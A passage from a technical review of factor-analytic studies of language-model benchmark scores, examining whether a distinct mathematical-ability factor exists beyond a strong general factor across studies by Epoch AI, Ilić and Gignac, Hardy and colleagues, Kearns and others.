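Maimon and colleagues used more tests and found more factors, eight across 44 tasks. The math tests shared factors with tests of different skills. A task called Math loaded at 0.49, and GSM8K at 0.39, on a factor labelled "Faithful Summarization & Quantitative Precision". SQuALity, a test of faithful summaries, had the highest loading on this factor, at 0.78. The factor therefore contributes more to the correlation between SQuALity and Math (0.78 × 0.49 = 0.38) than to the correlation between the two math tests (0.49 × 0.39 = 0.19). GSM8K loaded slightly more, at 0.46, on a factor for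 specialised knowledge that also included medical questions.

Maimon and colleagues suggest that summaries and calculations both require exactness. That is possible, but they interpreted the factors after seeing the loadings, with language models proposing the names. They also report that the factors reappeared when they left out 30% of the models, but before comparing the solutions, they rotated each new one to match the original as closely as possible. The eight factors together therefore describe a stable pattern, but this check can't show that dividing the pattern into exactness and the other seven factors is correct.

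The results depend on the number of factors as well as their rotation. *Sloth* (2024), which models how skills grow with model size and training data, has three skills, labelled reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. In a version with only two skills, instruction following merged with the others.

### A single factor in 156 models

The largest recent search of this kind found only one factor. As a first step toward building a new test, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. All ten benchmarks loaded on it, with loadings from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond.

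AIME 2025, the only math benchmark, had the fifth-highest loading, at 0.870. Two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, had higher loadings, at 0.926 and 0.922. If one factor explains everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For AIME 2025, that is 0.82 with GPQA Diamond (0.870 × 0.943) and 0.81 with LiveCodeBench (0.870 × 0.926).

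The general factor accounts for 0.870² = 76% of the variance in AIME 2025 scores. If chance accounts for another 10%, as in the earlier example with a reliability of 0.90, the remaining 14% is specific to this test. It might reflect mathematical ability, the short numerical answers or familiarity with old contest problems. Factor analysis includes this 14% in the error term because no other benchmark in the sample shares it. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same construct. Their results support a strong general factor, but they could not have detected a separate math factor.

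### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes a single dimension from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

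Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, because models tested on several link the benchmarks together. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder. A new model's score on either test then helps place it on the common scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version that also estimates the uncertainty, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

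The predictions are good, but narrower factors could explain some of the variance they miss. They explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues chose a single dimension for simplicity and acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture capabilities. They also suspect that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Dividing a benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its influence on the index, and FrontierMath is included as two benchmarks, Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4. The general scale may therefore partly measure mathematical ability.

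Epoch AI's separate math index does not show that a math factor exists either. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its math scores alone. A model with a math index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. But Epoch AI needs only two math benchmarks for this estimate and lets users build an index from any benchmarks they choose. Some models would also score above their general index on an arbitrary selection of benchmarks. Better evidence for a math factor would be that models that score higher on FrontierMath than the general index predicts also tend to do so on the mock AIME.

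### General capability and "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions in the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance. The table gives seven of the larger weights for that component and all seven that he lists for the second.

| First component | Weight | Second component | Weight |
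|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.30 | The Agent Company (office work) | 0.42 |
| Aider polyglot (coding) | 0.29 | OSUniverse (using a computer) | 0.37 |
| Mock AIME | 0.28 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.35 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 0.25 | Factorio Learning Environment (a game) | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 0.23 | FrontierMath, Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| GSO-Bench (coding) | 0.22 | VPCT (physics in images) | −0.28 |
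| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 0.19 | VideoMME (video) | −0.35 |

The first component gives mathematics, science and coding similar weights, as a general factor would. The second component separates agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, from vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When Burnham showed the second component to a colleague, the colleague answered, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

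This component probably reflects differences between developers more than differences in mathematics. It is not a math factor in reverse, because a math factor ought to involve all three math benchmarks. The mock AIME and FrontierMath's lower tiers are not among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights, so neither can have a weight beyond 0.26 in either direction. GPT-4o-mini is also among the five models at the same end as GPT-5, although it is much weaker overall. Burnham took the component as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately.

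In the parallel analysis, the second component was only slightly larger than those from random data. This test is hard to pass when the first component already explains half the variance, so the result is stronger evidence than the narrow margin suggests. However, the treatment of missing scores is a reason for caution.

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and Epoch AI's has many gaps. Burnham kept only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. He converted the scores to log odds and filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight. If 30 benchmarks remained, a model with eight actual scores would have 22 estimated ones.

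Filling in missing scores this way could hide a math factor. Suppose a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, and has a score on the mock AIME but not on FrontierMath. The five most similar models are chosen using all the benchmarks it has taken, most of which are not mathematical, so they are probably ordinary at mathematics. The method therefore gives the model an ordinary FrontierMath score. The model's advantage then appears on only one of the two math benchmarks, which weakens any agreement between them beyond what general ability explains. The estimated scores also follow general ability more smoothly than real scores do, which probably enlarges the first component.

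The same method could exaggerate differences between developers. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its estimated scores will reflect their strengths and weaknesses, making the family look more uniform than it is. Epoch AI later found much the same pattern with its separate indices, which do not fill gaps in this way, so the method does not fully explain Claude's profile. However, the math index was within one point of the general index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

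### How many math benchmarks a search needs

The table compares the six main searches by the number of math benchmarks they included.

| Search | All benchmarks | Math benchmarks | Where mathematics appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 2 | With tests of bias, truthfulness and reasoning |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 | 1 | With coding |
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 | 2 | With summarisation and specialised knowledge |
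| Cai and colleagues | 12 | 2 | On a dimension defined by MATH, with MMLU |
| Epoch AI (Burnham) | Fewer than 40 | At least 3 | On the general component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 1 | On the general factor |

With only one math benchmark, a search can't find a separate math factor, because there is no second math benchmark to correlate it with. Two math benchmarks give a single correlation beyond what the general factor explains, such as the 0.16 in case A. That correlation could come from math loadings of 0.4 and 0.4, or of 0.5 and 0.32. It could also come from something else the two tests share, such as problems from the same contests.

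Three math benchmarks give three extra correlations, just enough to calculate their three loadings on the math factor. If rᵢⱼ is the extra correlation between benchmarks i and j, the first benchmark's loading is √(r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃). Four benchmarks give six extra correlations but have only four loadings, which leaves two correlations to check whether one math factor explains all six.

Only Burnham's search had at least three math benchmarks, and two of those were tiers of FrontierMath. Tier 4 was so hard at the time that it could barely distinguish most models. The other searches had fewer math benchmarks, so even a strong math factor could easily have gone unnoticed or merged with a broader one. Still, in the searches with two math benchmarks, there was no sign that the two formed a group separate from other tests. In Burnell's data, GSM8K was as close to a bias test as to MATH. In Maimon's, a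 summarisation test was the strongest of the other tests on the same factor as Math.

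## Tests of a proposed factor structure

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which tests should load on which factor and check whether that structure can reproduce the observed correlations. They can test, for example, whether GSM8K and MATH share a math factor on which a history quiz does not load. Two large studies of language models used this method, and both found a strong general factor. Neither was a fair test of a math factor, because one split its five math tests between two supposed abilities and the other had only one math benchmark.

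### How a confirmatory test works

The equation is the same as in an exploratory search, x = Lf + e, but researchers set some of the loadings in L to zero beforehand. To test for a math factor, they might fix the history quiz's loading on it at zero and let a computer estimate the loadings of GSM8K and MATH. The zeros remove most of the freedom to rotate the factors. The structure then implies a correlation matrix

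R* = LΦLᵀ + E

where Φ contains the correlations between the factors and E the error variances. The computer looks for the loadings that bring R* as close as possible to the observed correlations. If a large gap remains, the structure is wrong. Desai and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they compared one trait with two for each pair of benchmarks.

A proposed factor structure can be tested only if it has fewer adjustable numbers than there are correlations to explain. Six tests have 15 correlations between them, and a single factor has six loadings, one for each test. The difference, nine, is called the degrees of freedom.

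The chi-square statistic, χ², measures the gap between the implied and observed correlations. It grows with the sample, so among thousands of AI models even a trivial gap looks significant. Researchers therefore also use the root mean square error of approximation,

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

where df is the degrees of freedom and N the number of AI models. Lower is better, and the usual limit is 0.06 or 0.08. They often report the comparative fit index (CFI) as well, with 0.95 as a stricter standard than the 0.90 mentioned earlier. A good fit on these measures shows only that a structure could have produced the correlations, and other structures may fit just as well.

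### Five rival structures

Researchers usually choose between five structures, which differ in what they imply about mathematics. The table gives the correlations each one predicts, assuming for simplicity that all tests have equal loadings.

| Structure | Mathematical ability | Two math tests | A math and a history test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Unrelated to other abilities | λ² | 0 |
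| Single factor | Nothing apart from general ability | λ² | λ² |
| Correlated factors | Distinct, but correlated with other abilities | λ² | λ²φ |
| Hierarchical | Distinct, but partly a result of general ability | λ² | λ²γₘγₕ |
| Bifactor | What math tests share beyond general ability | a² + b² | a² |

λ is a test's loading on the factor for its subject, or on the single factor if there is only one. φ is the correlation between the math and history factors, and γₘ and γₕ are the loadings of those two factors on the general factor. In the bifactor structure, a is a test's loading on the general factor and b is its loading on the narrower factor.

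The last three structures can all reproduce case A, in which two tests of one subject correlate at 0.80 and tests of different subjects at 0.64. The correlated structure does so with λ = 0.894 and φ = 0.80, the hierarchical one with γₘ = γₕ = 0.894, and the bifactor one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. Researchers need at least four subjects to test a hierarchical structure against a correlated one, because four subjects have six correlations between their factors, which the hierarchical structure must reproduce with four loadings.

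The hierarchical structure also constrains individual tests more than the bifactor structure does. General ability affects a math test only through mathematical ability, so every math test must depend on general ability and the specifically mathematical part of that ability in the same ratio. If γₘ is 0.894, the ratio is 2 to 1 (0.894 to 0.447) for both GSM8K and FrontierMath. In a bifactor structure, GSM8K could depend almost entirely on general ability while FrontierMath also depended heavily on the math factor. This flexibility helps the bifactor structure fit the data, whether or not it is correct.

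### A structure borrowed from human intelligence

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) took its structure from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is also Freiesleben's starting point. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They assigned 12 tests to four abilities: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. The structure was hierarchical, with a general factor above all four abilities.

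The proposed factor structure divided the five math tests between two abilities. Three sets of MMLU questions, ranging from elementary mathematics to abstract algebra, counted as tests of quantitative knowledge. GSM8K and another set of elementary MMLU problems counted as tests of fluid reasoning, as did HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

This structure failed. For two of the four factors, the variance left over after the general factor's contribution was negative, which is impossible because the general factor would have to explain more than 100% of the differences in those abilities. Ilić and Gignac's grouping of the tests may be part of the reason. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two math tests in its group, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a common-sense test they had placed in the reading group. The failure is therefore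 evidence against this grouping, not against a math factor. They did not report a structure with a factor made up of all five math tests and no others.

They went on to explore the data without a fixed structure. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, but neither one factor nor two fitted well, and the two factors correlated at 0.78. Finally they fitted a bifactor structure with a general factor for all 12 tests and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They also allowed an extra correlation within each of three pairs of very similar tests, such as those on US and European history. This structure had a χ² of 250.42 with 44 degrees of freedom, so

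RMSEA = √[(250.42 − 44) / (44 × 590)] = 0.089

That is slightly above the researchers' limit of 0.08, but the CFI was 0.984 and they judged the fit acceptable. They chose this structure after seeing the others fail, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The general factor explained 66% of the variance. The math tests loaded only on this factor, and a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading (0.96). The published correlations also suggest there is no separate math factor. The five math tests correlate no more strongly with one another than with the other seven tests (0.64 on average in both cases). The set with the highest loading correlates more strongly with questions about health (0.86) than with GSM8K (0.80).

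The other seven tests, however, correlate at 0.91 with one another, so the tetrad products are unequal (0.64 × 0.91 = 0.58 and 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41). One factor is therefore not enough, but these correlations do not determine whether the additional factor belongs to the math tests, the other tests or both. Ilić and Gignac assigned it to knowledge and reading. The math tests then define the general factor, which would explain why one of them has the highest loading. The same averages also fit a structure with a math factor and a knowledge factor that correlate at 0.64 / √(0.64 × 0.91) = 0.84. In that structure, mathematical ability is distinct from knowledge but closely related to it.

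The math scores were also noisy. On three of the four sets of MMLU math questions, the median model scored between 29% and 33%, where guessing would give 25%. Two sets of elementary problems from the same part of MMLU correlated at only 0.35. Correcting every correlation for the reliabilities in the paper raises the average correlation among the math tests to about 0.75 and between math and other tests to about 0.71. This creates a gap in favour of a math factor, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence for one.

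The general factor was stronger than in people, for whom it usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac attribute this partly to long and very reliable tests. But the average correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They also acknowledge that their tests covered a narrow range of abilities, with none on spatial ability or short-term memory, which may have made the general factor appear stronger.

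They called the factor "artificial general ability" because they were not sure it was intelligence. In their view, an intelligence test has to present new problems, and language models train on so much text that they may already have learned to solve most of the problems on these tests. The factor might then measure achievement, or how much a model has learned, rather than how well it handles unfamiliar problems. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Experts would write a new battery of intelligence tests, and the computer would have to take them without specific preparation. The same doubt would apply to a math factor. Models could differ consistently in mathematics because some had practised more school problems, and that difference might not carry over to a new kind of problem.

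### Whether people and AI models share a structure

Borrowing a structure from human psychology assumes that a test measures the same thing in AI models as in people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should check it before they apply human tests to language models. With an intercept ν for each question, the factor equation becomes

x = ν + Lf + e

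A weak form of invariance requires only that people and AI models have the same loadings L. Stricter forms also require the same intercepts and errors. If the intercepts differ, a person and a model with the same level of ability will get different scores on the same question.

*Position* gives an example of a personality test that lacks invariance when language models take it. Either the test is flawed, or personality works differently in language models, if they have personalities at all. A math test could also lack invariance. A long multiplication problem tests a child's care in carrying digits, but a model that can run Python only has to write the right command. Children and models might both score 90% on such problems, yet the problems' loadings on mathematical ability could be quite different in the two groups.

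One way to compare two sets of loadings is the congruence coefficient,

φ = Σlᵢmᵢ / √(Σlᵢ² × Σmᵢ²)

where lᵢ is question i's loading in people and mᵢ its loading in AI models. (This φ is unrelated to the correlation between factors.) The coefficient equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used congruence to test 37 language models as stand-ins for human respondents to workplace surveys. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average congruence with people was 0.859, which looks high. But random arrangements already produced an average of 0.764, because the questionnaire has 17 questions and three factors. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance could explain, including one with a congruence of 0.856.

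The general factor was also too strong in the models' answers. On all four surveys, its share of the questions' shared variance was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than in human answers. Subscales that are distinct in human answers merged in the models' answers.

This resembles the unusually strong general factor in ability tests, but the two findings may have different causes. The surveys concern attitudes and behaviour at work, which have no right answers, and the models were imitating people. Ilić and Gignac studied differences in how many questions models answer correctly. A direct comparison for mathematics would require giving the same math and non-math tests to large groups of people and of AI models.

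### What remains of MATH after the general factor

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared rival structures on a much larger scale, using 4,287 models' answers to individual questions from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks are the hardest level of MATH, the science test GPQA, the reasoning collection BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). Every structure except the single-factor one had a separate factor for each benchmark.

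Analysing all of the roughly 20,000 questions together was impractical, so the researchers drew a small random sample from each benchmark, fitted every structure to the sampled questions and repeated this 400 times. They added a sixth structure, the correlated bifactor, in which the narrower factors can correlate with one another. The table gives each structure's average fit and its AUC (the measure of prediction that Desai and colleagues used) for answers the researchers had held back.

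| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.090 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | 0.059 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The independent structure fits worst because it implies that a model's MATH answers are unrelated to its GPQA answers. It still predicts held-out answers with a high AUC, because the best guide to a model's answer on one MATH question is its answers to other MATH questions. So a high AUC is poor evidence about how abilities are related.

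Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure. It fitted significantly better than each of the four simpler structures in all the repeated samples. The correlated bifactor structure fitted the correlations even better but predicted new answers much worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise.

But even the bifactor structure did not fit well in absolute terms. Its RMSEA met the usual limit of 0.06, but its CFI was 0.84, far short of the usual 0.95. The researchers argue that these limits come from studies with a few hundred participants and may not suit thousands of AI models. They also found that all the structures tended to underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. In human data, bifactor structures are known to exaggerate the general factor and to absorb question similarities that have nothing to do with ability. Nobody has studied whether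 they do the same for language models.

The MATH factor had a reliability of 0.62 on held-back data, close to IFEval's 0.68 and well above the other four benchmark factors, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.29. The MATH questions therefore share something beyond general ability. Answer format may partly explain the difference in reliability, because MATH and IFEval require free answers while the other four benchmarks are multiple choice. Lucky guesses add noise to multiple-choice scores and make any narrower factor harder to measure.

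The researchers then estimated how each factor varies with a model's size and training. A slope of 1.05 means that a model with ten times as many parameters scores 1.05 higher on that factor, other things being equal. They also calculated a reliability for each slope,

reliability = β² / (β² + τ²)

where β is the slope and τ measures how much it varies from one estimate to another. The table gives the estimates for three of the factors, with their reliabilities in brackets.

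| | General factor | MATH factor | IFEval factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 1.05 (0.97) | 0.13 (0.18) | −0.08 (0.39) |
| Uses a chat template | −0.22 (0.86) | 0.29 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) |
| Trained for chat | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.92 (0.79) | −0.84 (0.72) |
| Tuned for a particular domain | −1.16 (0.98) | −0.43 (0.86) | −0.80 (0.95) |
| Merged from other models | −0.65 (0.89) | −0.58 (0.80) | −0.79 (0.95) |
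| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.61 (0.87) | −0.86 (0.91) |
| Continued pretraining | −1.51 (0.99) | −0.74 (0.79) | −1.05 (0.86) |

The general factor rises steadily with model size, but the MATH factor hardly does. The MATH factor's slope is 0.13 with a reliability of 0.18, which implies a τ of about 0.28. Because τ is more than twice the slope, even the slope's direction is uncertain. For the general factor, τ is about 0.18, and the slope is almost six times τ. Larger models score higher on MATH, but nearly all of that improvement comes through the general factor.

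The type of training has a more consistent relation to the MATH factor, with reliabilities between 0.79 and 0.87. The estimates for types of training are relative to a reference group, so the differences between them matter more than their signs. Models tuned for a particular domain score 0.49 higher on the MATH factor than models trained for chat. Such differences would appear if a math factor arose because some developers train more on mathematics. But the domain could equally be medicine or law, and the labels come from the people who uploaded the models. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as causal.

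The MATH factor may also partly measure whether a model presents its answer correctly. A chat template is a standard layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Models that use one do far better on IFEval, as expected, and somewhat better on MATH, where a program has to find the final answer. For every training label in the table, the MATH and IFEval estimates have the same sign, while those for GPQA and MuSR have the opposite sign. However, the estimates for MMLU-Pro also have the same signs as those for MATH, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, so answer format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

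The main limitation is that MATH was the only math benchmark, so this factor covers only what MATH questions share. That could be mathematical ability, but it could also be the style of American competition problems, the boxed answers or leaked solutions. Researchers could add questions from GSM8K and the AIME to test whether all three benchmarks share one narrower factor or each has its own.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) has a similar limit, although it used an exploratory method. It analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and extracted three factors, rotated with varimax. GSM8K questions loaded most strongly on one, HellaSwag questions on another and TruthfulQA questions on the third. The paper labels the GSM8K factor "quantitative reasoning", a name that would be more convincing if math questions from other benchmarks also loaded heavily on it. Because each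 factor's strongest loadings come from a different benchmark, the factors may reflect the benchmarks' formats as much as separate abilities.

### Shuffled benchmark labels

A seven-factor structure can fit well simply because it is flexible. To check for this, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the benchmark labels and fitted the structures again. Each group kept the same number of questions, but a group labelled MATH might now contain two MATH questions and several from GPQA and BBH.

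The shuffled bifactor structure still had an RMSEA of 0.058, within the conventional limit of 0.06. The RMSEA was 0.049 with the correct labels and 0.059 with a single factor, so by this measure the correct labels account for nearly all of the bifactor structure's advantage over a single factor. They account for only slightly more than half of the advantage in CFI, which was 0.76 for the single factor, 0.80 for the shuffled bifactor structure and 0.84 for the correct one.

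Random groups can improve the fit because a factor doesn't have to load on every question in its group. If a shuffled group contains two MATH questions, its factor can load on only those two. It can also capture similarities across benchmarks, such as a shared answer format. Hardy and colleagues concluded that benchmark labels only partly explain what questions have in common beyond the general factor.

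The correct labels therefore contain real information, but an acceptable RMSEA is almost no evidence of that. Because the check covers all six benchmarks at once, it does not show how much of the loss in fit came from breaking up MATH and how much from breaking up IFEval, whose factor was slightly more reliable. Swapping only the MATH questions with those from other benchmarks would show this.

### Subjects within a single exam

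Comparing subjects within one benchmark avoids some of these problems, because the questions share a format and the models take them under the same conditions. In a 2026 Stanford course project, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson asked whether the eight subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam measure separate abilities. They analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 multiple-choice questions, 78 of them in mathematics.

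The researchers could not use confirmatory factor analysis because 29 models are far too few to estimate the 91,378 correlations among the exam's 428 questions. They used four other methods and concluded that the exam measures one general reasoning factor.

Their main evidence was a statistic called hierarchical omega,

ω = (Σλⱼ)² / [(Σλⱼ)² + Σ(1 − λⱼ²)]

where λⱼ is question j's loading on the general factor. The result was 0.998, which they took to mean that the general factor accounts for 99.8% of the variance that the questions have in common. But they calculated the loadings from a model with only one factor. The formula therefore has no place for a math factor or any other subject factor, and treats everything outside the general factor as independent error.

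The large number of questions also pushes ω towards 1. If all 428 questions had weak loadings of 0.3, ω would still be 0.98. Including subject factors in the formula would not help much. If the questions were split equally among eight subjects and had the same loadings as in case A (0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on a subject factor), ω would be 0.97. ω indicates whether the total score is a good measure of general ability, and it can be very high even when the subjects are distinct.

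The other three methods could in principle detect separate subjects. In one, Sharma and colleagues compared questions by which models answered them correctly. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the three main components of these patterns. Random labels would explain about 1.6%, so a question's subject may have had a small effect.

They also calculated how strongly questions correlate after subtracting the correlation that the general factor implies. The average was −0.462 for two questions on the same subject and −0.466 for two on different subjects. Both are negative because right-or-wrong answers have lower correlations than the abilities behind them. The difference of 0.004 is negligible, which is the project's best evidence against separate subject factors. But the same-subject average covers all eight areas. Fewer than a fifth of the same-subject pairs are math questions,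 and the largest share comes from biology and medicine, which has 122 questions.

Finally, Sharma and colleagues estimated each model's ability in the four subjects with at least 50 questions and compared it with the model's overall ability. The correlation was 0.81 for mathematics, 0.86 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.87 for biology and medicine, and 0.87 for computer science. They treat the subject scores as nearly redundant, but a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance in mathematics unexplained, even though the overall score includes the math questions. Some of that unexplained variance must be measurement error. The correlation for mathematics is the lowest of the four, as expected if mathematics were partly distinct, but with 29 models its 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.91 and includes the other three values.

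The sample also contains little of the exam's mathematics. About 1,000 of the full exam's 2,500 questions are in mathematics. Most of the exam's questions require an exact short answer, and the researchers left these out because they are harder to grade automatically. The researchers also excluded eight of their original 37 models because too many answers were missing, and reasoning models were overrepresented among those eight.

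## Accounting for model size, release date and shared base models

Most of the studies so far pooled small models with large ones and old models with new ones. Larger and newer models tend to do better at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across such a sample, whatever they measure. Kearns removed the effect of size, and Krakauer removed the effect of release date. In both analyses, the average correlation fell by a quarter or less, and a strong general factor remained. Neither analysis found a math factor, but Kearns included no math benchmarks and Krakauer included only two.

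### How size makes unrelated skills correlate

Suppose four small models score 25, 25, 35 and 35 on a math test and 25, 35, 25 and 35 on a history test. Their math scores don't help predict their history scores. Four large models have the same pattern but score 40 points higher on both tests. The correlation is zero within each size group but 0.94 across all eight models, because every large model beats every small one on both tests.

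The usual remedy is regression. Researchers predict each score from the model's size (usually the logarithm of its number of parameters), subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left, the residuals. In this example the predictions are 30 for small models and 70 for large ones. Every residual is 5 or −5, and the residuals on the two tests are uncorrelated. For Pearson correlations and straight-line predictions, a formula gives the same result directly:

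r(x, y without s) = [r(x, y) − r(x, s) × r(y, s)] / √[(1 − r(x, s)²)(1 − r(y, s)²)]

where x and y are the two scores and s is size.

This correction can also remove real differences in ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading scores because older children have bigger feet and read better. Controlling for age removes that misleading correlation, but it also removes the progress children make in reading as they grow up. Similarly, if models became better at mathematics only by becoming larger, the residuals on two good math tests would be due to chance and would not correlate. A corrected correlation therefore shows only whether models of the same size differ consistently in mathematics.

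Controlling for size should make a math factor easier to see if that factor is unrelated to size. In case A, two math tests correlate at 0.80, and a math test and a history test at 0.64. Each test correlates at 0.8 with the general factor, so if size correlates at 0.7 with that factor, it correlates at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with each test. Controlling for size lowers the first correlation to 0.71 and the second to 0.48, so the gap grows from 0.16 to 0.23. Real data may behave this way, since Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises steeply with size and the MATH factor hardly at all. But the gap also grows in case B, which has no math factor, from 0.19 to 0.25, so researchers still need the tetrad test or a full factor model after controlling for size.

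### Is the general factor only a proxy for size?

Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly model size under another name. He tested this on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the collection of varied reasoning tasks, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks. One subtask asks a model to detect sarcasm, and another to name the shape that a piece of code draws. For each subtask, he predicted the score from the number of parameters n:

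score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the score expected from guessing, β is the value of log n at which the score is halfway between c and 1, and α sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask.

Removing these predictions lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. If the general factor were only size, the correlations should have dropped to around zero. The formula gives the same fall in correlation for a math and a history test in case A, where size accounts for about half the variance of a real general factor. The match is partly luck, because Kearns used rank correlations and curved predictions, but it is consistent with his estimate that size explains 47% of the variance in his dominant factor.

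Kearns bases his main argument on a comparison of factor models. In an ordinary linear model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and the next for 16%. He then let the AI models' size influence the factors and, at the same time, replaced the linear relation between factors and scores with a logistic one. In this "structured capabilities model", the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concluded that the dominant factor in the linear model had been "illusory", a proxy for scale.

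But he also fitted the logistic model without size, and the dominant factor disappeared there too.

| Model | Share of shared variance, largest factors | Variance in each factor that size explains |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, without size | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Logistic, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Logistic, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The two logistic models differ only in whether they include size, and their splits are almost identical, so the logistic transformation, not size, accounts for nearly all the change. The structured model treats size as a cause of the factors rather than removing its influence, and all three large factors still depend heavily on it. The factors may also correlate with one another, so a more general factor could still influence all of them. The split also depends on the choice of rotation.

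Kearns also cites the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower values are better. Adding size to the logistic model reduced the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743, although the RMSEA worsened slightly, from 0.062 to 0.068. The lower AIC is good evidence that size helps to predict BBH scores, but not that the AI models have no general ability apart from size.

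In a second experiment, Kearns held out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to learn how scores depend on those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model and 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' approach, which uses principal components. The difference was not significant (p = 0.637). A single subtask, about sequences of events in time, produced 70% of the difference. His test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Pairing them by subtask suits the design better and gives a p of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

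Neither p-value shows whether the factor model should include size, because the comparison was with principal components, not with the same factor model without size. The experiment's third method, which predicted from size alone, is more informative. Its average error was 3.561, about three times that of the structured model. An AI model's performance on other subtasks therefore provides much information that its parameter count does not.

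Kearns's experiments don't test for a math factor directly, so they leave open the question he raised about MATH and FrontierMath. BBH includes a multi-step arithmetic task, but Kearns left it out because the leaderboard did not report it for every model. Of the remaining subtasks, object counting is the closest to math, and it loaded most strongly on the same factor as film recommendations. The leaderboard also included MATH, but Kearns used only BBH subtasks, all of which were multiple choice.

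### Training data and reasoning

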